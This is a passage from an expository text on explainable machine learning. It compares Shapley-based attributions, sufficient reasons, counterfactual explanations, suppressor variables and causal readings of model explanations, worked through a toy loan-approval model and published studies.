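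Trying a change is a safer way to find out what it would do. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes when the output's rate of change has a known limit. Suppose we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five random queries detect such an effect over 90% of the time. If several features may have to change together, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features and reaches about 20,000 for ten, which is a lot for one explanation but feasible for a computer. However, the limit on the rate of change must come from another source, as with the extra guarantees that Günther and colleagues recommend.

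### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such tools. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features came top, in what order and with which sign, but not about differences in the numbers themselves, which 24 of them thought could not be compared between methods.

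Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement between methods by applying LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

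Two rankings can differ without either being wrong. In model C above, SHAP gives income a negative score because the applicant's output is below average, but the gradient is positive because earning slightly more would help her. Sarpong and Commey say that the question of which attribution is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

But the people who use these tools don't seem to choose between them on that basis. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested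 measuring fidelity. Choosing by intuition is especially risky when the explanation is meant to reveal unexpected behavior in a model.

### Different models, same predictions

Later studies keep the method fixed and vary the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares the SHAP scores of models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 pairs. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was below 0.5. The scores mostly agreed when the models were of the same type, but often differed between tree-based and linear models. A linear model cannot represent an interaction, such as a job that matters only if the payment record is clean, so it has to spread the effect over separate features.

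Thackshanaramana calls this an "explanation lottery" because the reasons a defendant receives may depend on which type of model an institution happened to choose. This is a fair complaint about the institution's choice, but it doesn't show that any of the explanations is wrong. Two models that agree on all the recorded cases can still be different functions, like the two postcode models, and accurate descriptions of different functions should differ.

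Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a related result about retraining. Suppose two features are so closely correlated that equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same whichever model we train must then be wrong about one of the models. So no ranking can reflect each model correctly, stay stable under retraining and also rank every pair of features. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. (They describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both, and the theorem concerns what users can infer from methods that do.)

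Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the scores, which brings reversals below 1% and shows interchangeable features as tied. This is a clear improvement for a scientist who wants to know which features carry information. It is less suitable for a refused applicant, because only one of the models refused her and the average may not describe that model. It is reasonable to require claims about the data to be stable under retraining, but a statement about one model's inputs and outputs need not be.

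### How far explanations follow predictions

If an attribution explains a prediction, we might expect the two to change together. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues tested this in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2023), using 30,000 small image classifiers that other researchers had trained on four datasets. The networks shared the same 4,970-parameter design but differed in training settings such as the optimiser and the initial weights. Karimi and colleagues measured how much each setting affected a network's predictions and the explanations from four methods that highlight important pixels, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. For comparison, they added an artificial "explanation" that repeated the prediction, so each setting affected both equally.

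None of the four methods came close to this ideal. For plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the correlation between the two effects was moderate at best. Karimi and colleagues then shuffled the predictions and recomputed the explanations to separate the influence training settings have through the prediction from the influence they have in other ways. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence did not pass through the prediction. The gap between the methods and the ideal was wider for the more accurate networks, which people are most likely to use.

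Karimi and colleagues did not test SHAP or larger networks, so their results may not hold for either. Their ideal is also questionable, because a good explanation should sometimes change even when the prediction doesn't. For example, the loan model and a model that reads only *P* both approve the applicant (1, 1, 1), but her job scores 1/12 under the first and 0 under the second. Networks with different training settings can likewise reach the same answer from different pixels, so some of the influence that bypassed the predictions may reflect real differences between the networks. The experiment cannot separate these differences from errors in the explanations.

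## Inputs that guarantee an output, and changes that would alter it

An attribution assigns a number to every feature, but an applicant may only want to know which of her features guaranteed the decision. The loan model approves the applicant (1, 1, 1), who has a stable job (*J*), a clean payment record (*P*) and a home (*H*). Her job and record were enough, because the model approves everyone who has both. Her record and home would also have been enough.

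Each of these pairs is a *sufficient reason*, which many researchers call an abductive explanation. A set *S* of features is sufficient for the output at *v* if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*) for every input *x* that has the same values as *v* on *S*. It is a sufficient reason if removing any one feature would also break this guarantee. For (1, 1, 1), the set {*J*, *P*, *H*} is sufficient, but it isn't a sufficient reason because we could drop either *J* or *H*. The sufficient reasons are {*J*, *P*} and {*P*, *H*}.

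A sufficient reason cannot include removable features, which excludes cases like hexed salt. For the refused applicant (1, 0, 1), the only sufficient reason is {*P*}, because owning a home adds nothing to the guarantee. A sufficient reason need not be the shortest one. For example, the applicant (0, 0, 0) has two, {*P*} and {*J*, *H*}.

### Finding a sufficient reason

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use a procedure that starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. For (1, 1, 1), it could go like this:

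1. Let *J* vary while *P* = 1 and *H* = 1. The output is always 1, so drop *J*.
2. Let *P* vary as well, so that only *H* = 1 is fixed. The output can now be 0, so keep *P*.
3. Let *H* vary instead, so that only *P* = 1 is fixed. The output can again be 0, so keep *H*.

The result is {*P*, *H*}. If we had tried to drop *H* first, we would have got {*J*, *P*}. The order in which we try to drop features determines which reason the applicant hears, and she might wrongly conclude that the feature missing from that reason made no difference.

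With *n* features, the procedure makes only *n* checks, but each check must cover every combination of values for the features that may vary. A single query that returns a different output refutes a claim of sufficiency, but proving the claim with queries requires trying every combination, which is rarely feasible. Programs therefore usually translate the model's formula into logical or numerical constraints, add the condition that the output must differ, and pass everything to a solver. The solver either finds an input that meets the constraints or proves that there is none.

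The computation needed to find a sufficient reason depends on the type of model. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) report in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that it grows only polynomially with the model's size for several types, while for others the problem is computationally hard. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features each. For models that combine many decision trees, a sufficient reason took 1.5 seconds to find and contained nine features, on average.

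In tests on neural networks with at most 1,121 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, the sufficient reasons contained about 20 features on average, although the datasets had only about 27. A guarantee that requires 20 features to stay fixed may be correct, but it applies to few other people and is hard to take in.

For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues describe a weaker version that replaces "every possible input" with "every input in a sample". This is quick to check and needs only queries, but the guarantee covers only the inputs in the sample. For example, the outsider's first four queries to the loan model all had *H* = 0. In that sample the model refused everyone without a job, so {*J*} would count as a sufficient reason for refusing (0, 1, 0). The real sufficient reason is {*J*, *H*}, because the model approves (0, 1, 1).

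### Relevant features and Shapley scores

In this literature, a feature is *relevant* to an output if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason for that output. All three features are relevant to the approval of (1, 1, 1), but only the payment record is relevant to the refusal of (1, 0, 1). Even so, her job and home each have a Shapley score of +1/24.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that the mismatch can be much worse. Irrelevant features can score higher than relevant ones, and relevant features can score 0. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four binary features. The model outputs 1 only when the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0, and the only sufficient reason is that the last three features are 0. The first feature is therefore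 irrelevant, but its Shapley score is 0.17, while the others score −0.12 each.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features, with every input equally likely. They report how many functions have each problem for at least one of their 16 inputs. Their totals also show how common each problem is among individual inputs, and this figure is much lower for the more serious problems.

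| Problem | Share of functions | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than 0 | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a score of 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all, ignoring signs | 1.9% | 0.2% |

A revised version of *Explainability is Not a Game* gives an example where the only relevant feature gets a score of 0. A college's model predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It predicts 1 for every honours student, so for an honours student from a city who studies sciences, her honours status is the only sufficient reason for the prediction. The average prediction over all inputs is 17/12, so learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected number to 1. If we already know that she studies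 sciences, the average is 1/2, and learning the same fact raises it to 1. Over all the orders in which we could learn her features, these effects cancel exactly.

The other two features are irrelevant but get scores of 0.08 and −0.5. If we change the predictions for arts students without honours from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, honours status gets the largest score, even though the predictions for honours students stay the same.

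The problem extends beyond simple models defined by small tables. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, extend the results to other kinds of features and to models with more than two classes, and Létoffé and colleagues give an example with a continuous function of real numbers. These results show that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in models that people use.

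A better reply is that the scores measure something other than relevance. They divide the difference between the model's output and its average output among the features, and in all these examples they do so correctly. Létoffé and colleagues call scores "misleading" unless they give 0 to every irrelevant feature and to no others, so scores can be misleading in this sense and still divide that difference correctly.

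Relevance also leaves out information that someone who wanted a different output would need. In the four-feature model, changing any one of the last three features of (0, 0, 0, 0) turns the output into 1, but only because the first feature, which counts as irrelevant, is 0. If the first feature were 1, changing the others would have no effect.

The criticism does succeed against some claims people have made for Shapley scores. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which states that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This is true if "no influence" means that the feature never changes the average output, whatever else we know, but false if it means that the feature could not have affected this applicant's result. The job's score of +1/24 for (1, 0, 1) is a counterexample to the second reading.

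### A repair to the scores

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) keep Shapley's formula but change *v*(*S*), the value assigned to a set of features *S*. The value is 1 if *S* is sufficient for the output and 0 if it isn't, rather than the average output. A feature then gets credit in each order in which adding it makes the set sufficient.

For (1, 1, 1), this rule gives 2/3 to the payment record and 1/6 each to the job and the home. For (1, 0, 1), the record gets 1 and the other features get 0. In the college example, honours status gets 1. The rule gives 0 to all irrelevant features and to no others.

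However, the new scores no longer reflect the size of the output. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can't show whether a feature pushed a predicted risk up or down, or how far. Computing them also requires many tests of sufficiency. Létoffé and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, approximates the scores, and for complex models it checks sufficiency only on a sample.

They compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. Mean similarity ranged from 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the tools are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong given the iris result. The comparison also can't establish which tool is better, because the two are designed to measure different things. For an applicant who asks which of her features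 mattered to a yes/no decision, the repaired scores seem more suitable, provided someone can calculate them reliably.

### The nearest input with a different output

The applicant (1, 0, 0) has a job but a bad record and no home. Her bad record is a sufficient reason for her refusal because it guaranteed that outcome. She may be more interested in what would have led to approval, and a clean record is the only single change that would have done so.

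Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of answer for people affected by automated decisions. Their counterfactual explanation names the values that led to an output, and states other values that would have led to a different output if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, it describes the smallest change that works. To find an input *x*′ with the desired output *y*′ as close as possible to the original input *x*, they solve

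arg min over *x*′, max over *λ*, of *λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The first term penalises candidates whose output is far from *y*′, and the second penalises distance from the original input. In practice, they increase *λ* in steps until the output is close enough to *y*′. For the distance *d*, they suggest dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature varies in the data, and adding up the results. A change to a feature that varies widely then counts for less. This distance also tends to favour changes to only a few features. (It doesn't work for most yes/no features, whose median absolute deviation is zero, so for the loan model we can simply count changes.)

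The choice of distance can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For one white student with an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the network predicted a grade slightly above the mean. The researchers asked what would have made the prediction exactly average. With ordinary squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. With their preferred distance, the exam score dropped to 34 and the grade average stayed at 3.1. For another student, the ordinary distance produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible.

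Wachter and colleagues found that, under their preferred distance, every counterfactual for the two black students in their table changed race as well as the exam score. This showed that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the things the output depends on.

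Even when everyone agrees on the distance, there can be a tie. For the applicant (0, 1, 0), either a job or a home would have been enough. If the lender mentions only the home, she may not realise that a job would have done just as well. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, and choosing them partly by which features the person can change. (Whether she can change one feature without affecting others is a further question.)

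We could avoid choosing by listing all the nearest alternatives, as in "The model would have approved you if you had had a job or a home". Ignatiev and colleagues tried this for the tree models in their experiments. The search did not finish within five minutes in 428 of the 3,755 cases. In the rest, the median number of nearest alternatives was 19 and the maximum was 17,697. Somebody usually has to select a few, and the lender may not select the ones most useful to the applicant.

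### How much one changed input explains

In *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) argue that even a well-chosen counterfactual is a poor explanation by itself. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate who earns $32,000, and tells him that he would have got it if he earned $35,000. He still doesn't know how much his income matters compared with his age or education, whether the model's output rises steadily with income or jumps at $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA.

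They conclude that an explanation also needs an equation that relates the features to the output, supports the counterfactual, and is at least approximately true near the case in question. They point out that physicists look for governing equations and would not accept a few changed cases instead.

The loan model confirms their description of what is missing. If the lender tells the applicant (1, 0, 0) only that she would have been approved with a clean record, 64 functions remain possible, as for (1, 0, 1). These include the real model and one that approves everyone with a clean record. If she cleared her record and then lost her job, the real model would refuse her and the other would approve her. She cannot tell from the counterfactual which would happen.

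The equation *P* × max(*J*, *H*) would settle this, but outsiders rarely have an exact equation. White and d'Avila Garcez recommend their own method, CLEAR, which fits an equation to the model's outputs near the input and checks it against real counterfactuals. In their example, a neural network gives a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raises the probability to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation predicts 0.61. CLEAR reports this error, but its equation is still a surrogate for the model, and in this case the counterfactual alone is more accurate.

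White and d'Avila Garcez also accept that people need different amounts of explanation. They suggest that a bank customer might need only a chart of the most important features and some counterfactuals. A counterfactual fully answers a question such as "Would a clean record have been enough?" It is inadequate only for someone who wants to know how the model would treat other cases.

We can also make a counterfactual more informative without giving the whole equation. If the lender adds that a clean record is the *only* single change that would have worked, the applicant (1, 0, 0) learns the outputs for all three inputs that differ from hers in one feature. With her own refusal, she now knows four outputs, which leaves only 16 possible functions.

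Ignatiev and colleagues instead propose adding what must stay the same for the change to work. They first find a minimal change that alters the output, here a clean record, which gives the input (1, 1, 0). Then they look for a sufficient reason for the new output that includes the changed feature. Here that reason is {*J*, *P*}, so the lender could tell the applicant, "With a clean record you would get the loan as long as you kept your job, whether or not you owned a home." The bare counterfactual left out this interaction between record and job.

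In Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments, this method always found a counterfactual. For the tree models, it took an average of 2.1 seconds and changed an average of two features, while an implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method changed about 20 and found a working counterfactual in only 92% of cases. Counting changed features somewhat favours Ignatiev and colleagues' method, because Wachter and colleagues' method minimises a distance instead. Another tool, DiCE, changed 2.3 features on average, but its counterfactuals came without the guarantee.

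The guarantee can be unwieldy, though. For the neural networks, the median explanation changed one feature but required 17 others to stay the same. The guarantee also requires access to the model's formula, whereas anyone who can query the model can confirm an ordinary counterfactual with one query.

### Why reasons and changes must overlap

A sufficient reason is a set of an input's feature values that guarantees the output, and a counterfactual is a set of changes to that input that alters the output. Every sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every counterfactual. If they shared none, we could make the changes without touching any feature in the sufficient reason, and the output would have to both stay the same and change, which is impossible.

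The table lists the sufficient reasons for several applicants, along with the sets of features that would alter the output if we changed them all. Both kinds of set are minimal, so if we removed any feature, the rest would no longer be enough to guarantee the output or to alter it.

| Applicant (*J*, *P*, *H*) | Output | Sufficient reasons | Minimal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | {*J*, *P*}, {*P*, *H*} | {*P*}, {*J*, *H*} |
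| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | {*P*} | {*P*} |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | {*J*, *H*} | {*J*}, {*H*} |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | {*P*}, {*J*, *H*} | {*J*, *P*}, {*P*, *H*} |

We can derive either list from the other. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets of features that share a feature with every minimal change, and the same holds with the two swapped. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves this by building on earlier work about inconsistent sets of formulas. A feature therefore occurs in some sufficient reason if and only if it occurs in some minimal change, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. Defining a relevant feature through counterfactuals would thus have given the same result.

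There can be far more sufficient reasons for an output than minimal changes that would alter it. Suppose that a lender requires at least one document from each of ten pairs, and an applicant supplies all 20. There are ten minimal changes that would lose the approval, each removing both documents of one pair, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sufficient reasons, each consisting of one document from every pair. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that for a decision tree with yes/no features, a program can find all the minimal changes in polynomial time, but not all the sufficient reasons. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that it is often quicker to find the minimal changes first and work out the shortest sufficient reason from them, even though the second step is a hard problem in general.

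Someone who can only query the model can also use the overlap to test any proposed sufficient reason against each counterfactual they find. The outsider who sampled only applicants without homes thought {*J*} was a sufficient reason for refusing (0, 1, 0). If the outsider tries (0, 1, 1), the model approves it, so changing *H* alters the output. {*J*} and {*H*} have no feature in common, so {*J*} cannot be sufficient.

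## Causes inside the model and causes in the world

To find out whether a model would have approved a rejected loan applicant if her payment record had been clean, we can enter a clean record into the model and look at the output. This doesn't change her real record. If she spent two years clearing it, her savings or her job might also change, which would change other inputs to the model. Even if the model then approved her, we wouldn't know whether clearing the record had made her more likely to repay.

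Someone who asks whether the relationship between an input and an output is causal may therefore be asking any of three questions:

1. Does setting this input change the output?
2. Would changing the real thing that the input measures change the output?
3. Does that real thing cause the outcome the model predicts?

The answers can differ, and querying the model is only enough to answer the first.

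### Interventions and structural equations

To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside rather than observe it. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) illustrates the difference with a student whose grade equals *α* + *β* × (hours studied) + noise. This equation is structural, meaning it describes how the grade comes about. If her parents make her study another hour, her grade rises by *β* on average.

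A teacher who knows many students' grades could also fit an equation that predicts study hours from grades. Entering a higher grade for a student would raise the prediction, and so would actually giving her extra points. But the extra points would not change how long she had studied, because her grade did not cause her study hours.

A structural causal model is a set of structural equations, one for each variable. Each equation specifies how the variable's direct causes and some background factors determine its value. To represent an intervention on a variable, we replace its equation with the chosen value and keep all the others. Researchers write do(*x* = 3) for setting *x* to 3.

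The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged questions about such models on a "ladder of causation" with three rungs:

- Association: what should we expect of one variable when we observe another?
- Intervention: what would happen, on average, if we set a variable to some value?
- Counterfactual: what would have happened in this particular case if a variable had been different?

We can answer a counterfactual question by working out the background factors from what we observed, making the change, and using the equations to calculate its effects.

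### A model with two sensors

Suppose we want to measure a quantity *z*, but noise *h* distorts our sensor, so its reading is *x*₁ = *z* + *h*. A second sensor picks up only the noise, so *x*₂ = *h*. The model computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, which always equals *z*. Let *z* and *h* be independent, where *z* averages 5 and *h* averages 0. On one occasion, *z* is 5 and *h* is 2.

| | *z* | *h* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output |
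|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| We enter 3 for *x*₂ and leave *x*₁ alone | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| The noise itself rises to 3 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| The target rises to 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Raising the input *x*₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1. Raising the noise that *x*₂ measures leaves the output unchanged, because both readings go up and the model subtracts one from the other. The noise doesn't affect the target either. So for *x*₂ the answers to the three questions are yes, no and no.

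We get the row for higher noise by answering a counterfactual question. We infer from the readings 7 and 2 that *h* was 2 and *z* was 5. We then set *h* to 3 and recalculate the readings and the output.

Association and intervention also give different results here. The average output is 5 over all occasions, and it is also 5 over those on which *x*₂ happens to be 3. But if we enter 3 for *x*₂ on every occasion, the average output falls to 2, because *x*₁ still averages 5.

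### Credit for the second sensor

Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable. It contains no information about the target by itself, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that popular explanation methods wrongly treat such variables as important. The paper's example differs from this one only in a sign.

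In the observed case, both inputs are 2 above their averages, so SHAP's marginal scores are +2 for *x*₁ and −2 for *x*₂, even though the output is exactly average. Conditional scores don't solve the problem, since they are +0.5 and −0.5 if *z* and *h* follow bell curves of equal width.

Suppressors can get larger weights than informative features. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, only the first of two features is related to the target, but the noise in the two is correlated. If the noise variance is 0.8 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, and the correlation is 0.8, the best linear classifier gives the second feature a weight of −1.01 for every 1.00 on the first. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the output of popular methods on a similar two-feature problem and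 found that most of them give the suppressor a non-zero score.

Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to correct for this. A doctor who sees a high score for age might mistake it for a risk factor. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute such as sex to remove its influence from another feature. Deleting the attribute to correct the model could make it worse. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about an image model that uses a watermark only to cancel unwanted variation.

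The usual check on an attribution is to remove the features it ranks highly and see whether the model gets worse. The score for *x*₂ would pass this check, because without the second sensor every prediction would be off by *h*. A readable model wouldn't prevent the mistake either. A reader who can see the weights 1 and −1 in *x*₁ − *x*₂ could still conclude that the second sensor measures something about the target.

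One reply is that the model does use *x*₂. Janzing and colleagues call a program's inputs causes of its output. In that sense, *x*₂ affects the output at every possible input, and a method that gave it a score of 0 would be wrong about the function.

Haufe and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to speak of a model "using" a feature, and note that in an example like this one, intervening on the suppressor would not change the output. They mean an intervention on the real noise, which affects both readings. This doesn't contradict Janzing and colleagues, who mean an intervention on one number in the program.

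The disagreement is therefore mostly about what "important" should mean. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically dependent on the target. Under that definition, any score for *x*₂ is a false positive. But the definition doesn't depend on the model, so two models that used the same data in different ways would have the same important features.

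Haufe and colleagues are right that scores often don't support the conclusions people draw from them about diseases, discrimination or faulty data, but they haven't shown that the scores are false as statements about inputs and outputs. Pattern, one of the methods they recommend, relates a linear model to each feature separately, and it correctly rejects the suppressors in their examples. This helps a scientist looking for variables that carry information about a disease, but it would mislead an engineer who took a score of 0 to mean that the second sensor could be unplugged.

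### Experiments on the model

Researchers who study the causes of disease often can't experiment. If people who take a certain vitamin live longer, a hidden cause such as wealth may explain both the vitamin use and the longer life. When we choose a model's inputs ourselves, no hidden cause can interfere, because the output depends only on those inputs. Two queries that differ in one input therefore show the effect of that change for the given values of the other inputs.

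Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, explain that we can regard any such function as a causal model, with an arrow to the output from every input that can affect it. They think this view helps clarify what explanation methods do but provides nothing "formally new". We can observe all the variables and carry out any intervention we like. Causal theory is most useful for predicting the results of interventions that nobody can perform. Choosing a model's input is an intervention, but it requires no causal knowledge.

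This seems right for anyone who can query the model. But someone who has only a record of past decisions is in much the same position as the vitamin researchers. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) gives the example of an output that is the product of two inputs, each of which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Flipping either input flips the output, yet if the record leaves out the second input, the first will look unrelated to the output.

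### What a higher salary would do

People who want to reverse a decision usually have to change something in the world, which researchers call recourse. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes an applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model adds her salary to five times her balance and requires a total of $225,000. Her total is $200,000, so the lender refuses her.

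A counterfactual explanation of the usual kind would tell her that she needed a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary, so that

balance = 0.3 × salary + *U*,

where *U* covers everything else that affects the balance. Her own *U* is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. If her salary rose to $85,000, her balance would become 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and her total would be 85,000 + 140,000 = $225,000. Each extra dollar of salary adds $1 directly and $1.50 through her savings, so a rise of $10,000 is enough.

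The figure of $100,000 is correct if the balance stays at $25,000, so she would have to earn $25,000 more without saving any of it. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) recommends that a counterfactual explanation state such assumptions, for example that the applicant's savings will depend on her salary as before.

In this case the usual advice asks for too much, but it can also fail completely. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who learn that a higher rice field would have had a better predicted yield. If every 100 metres of height lowers the temperature by 1 °C, moving uphill changes temperature as well as height, and the prediction may not improve. They prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual is in general guaranteed to produce the counterfactual input if and only if those features don't affect other features.

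They instead search for the set of interventions that would reverse the decision with the least effort, once all the effects are included. They tried this on a German credit dataset, where a model had classified a 32-year-old man borrowing $1,938 over 24 months as a risk. The nearest counterfactual meant waiting six years. Their method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which took 42% less effort by their measure. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, advice based on the nearest counterfactual required 39% more effort on average for one type of model and 65% more for another.

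As expected, the older advice never required less effort than the new advice, because the new method could choose the same actions whenever they were best. The size of the reduction in effort also depends on equations that Karimi and colleagues fitted to the data after assuming which features affect which. They did not follow any real borrowers to see whether the advice worked.

The effect of an action also depends on whether it adds to a feature or fixes its value. If the applicant borrows $5,000 from her family, she adds to her balance and can go on saving as before. An intervention in the strict sense would fix the balance at $30,000, so that it no longer depended on her salary. Karimi and colleagues' method allows for both. It can also handle features, such as a credit score, that nobody can set directly but that other actions can change.

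The $85,000 figure depends on how salary affects savings, which no number of queries to the lender's model could reveal. If savings did not depend on salary, the figure would be $100,000 for the same model. To predict how a real change would affect the output, we need to know how the features affect each other, but not what makes people repay their loans.

### The same data with different causes

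Records of how the features vary together don't always provide this knowledge. Gao and Zhao show this with the product of two inputs, *Y* = *W*₁ × *W*₂. In the table below, a "toss" is a fair coin flip that gives 1 or −1.

| How the inputs arise | Score for *W*₁ | Score for *W*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *W*₁ and *W*₂ are separate tosses | 1 | 1 |
| *W*₁ is a toss, and *W*₂ is *W*₁ times another toss | 0 | 1 |
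| *W*₂ is a toss, and *W*₁ is *W*₂ times another toss | 1 | 0 |

The function is the same in all three cases, and so are the data, since *W*₁ and *W*₂ are always statistically independent. But when *W*₂ is *W*₁ times another toss, *Y* equals *W*₁ × *W*₁ × toss, which is the toss. Flipping *W*₁ in the world also flips *W*₂ and leaves the output unchanged, as raising the noise did in the two-sensor example.

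Gao and Zhao calculate the scores by redrawing the part of a variable that its causes do not determine, letting the effects spread, and comparing the new output *Y*′ with the old one. The score is Var(*Y* − *Y*′) / (2 Var(*Y*)), where Var is the variance. It is 0 if the output never changes and 1 if the new output is unrelated to the old. (Both scores can be 1 because each input affects the output only in combination with the other.)

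The measure's developers designed it for inputs that depend on each other. If one video on a website is an exact copy of another, they think the original should get all the credit for whatever the two explain. Similarly, the credit for an accurate weather forecast belongs to the forecasting model, not to the television presenter who reads it out.

This is a sensible way to find where the variation in an output comes from, but a score of 0 doesn't mean that changing a variable would have no effect. In the example, the presenter scores 0 only because they never misread the forecast. If they did, viewers would dress for the wrong weather. Users of the measure also have to supply the causal graph, and two people with different beliefs about it can get different scores from the same model and data.

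### When a partial dependence plot shows a cause

A partial dependence plot is a common way to show how a model responds to one feature. We set the feature to some value for everyone in the data, leave their other features as they are, and average the outputs. We repeat this for other values and plot the averages as a curve. The height of the curve at *x* is E[*f*(*x*, *C*)], where *f* is the model, *C* stands for the other features, and E is the average over the people in the data.

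The curve is always a correct average of what the model does when we set that input. Zhao and Hastie noticed that its formula is also identical to Pearl's back-door adjustment, which researchers use to infer the effect of an intervention from observational data. The plot can therefore sometimes show what would happen in the world. For this, the other features must meet two conditions:

- None of them is an effect of the feature we change.
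- Together they block every "back-door path", which is a route into the feature from its causes that could make it vary together with the outcome without affecting it.

If we only want to predict the model's output, the second condition always holds, because anything that affects the output must do so through the features. The first condition can still fail. In the salary example, the plot for salary would show the total rising by $1 for each extra dollar of salary, because the plot holds everyone's balance fixed. A real rise in salary also changes the balance, so the total rises by $2.50 for each extra dollar.

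Conclusions about the outcome itself, such as whether people repay, require both conditions and a model that closely matches how the outcome arises. Zhao and Hastie tried to draw such conclusions from data on house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that pollution did not affect the other recorded features, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that these features blocked all the back-door paths. In plots from three types of model, pollution seemed to make little difference to prices until it reached a fairly high level, where prices dropped. Zhao and Hastie do not claim that the drop is causal, because a common cause missing from the data could also have produced it.

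Models that predict about equally well may give different estimates of an input's effect. When Zhao and Hastie studied how a car's acceleration affects its fuel consumption, the plotted curves from different models differed even in direction. Zhao and Hastie recommend using such plots to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing them in an experiment or a carefully designed study.

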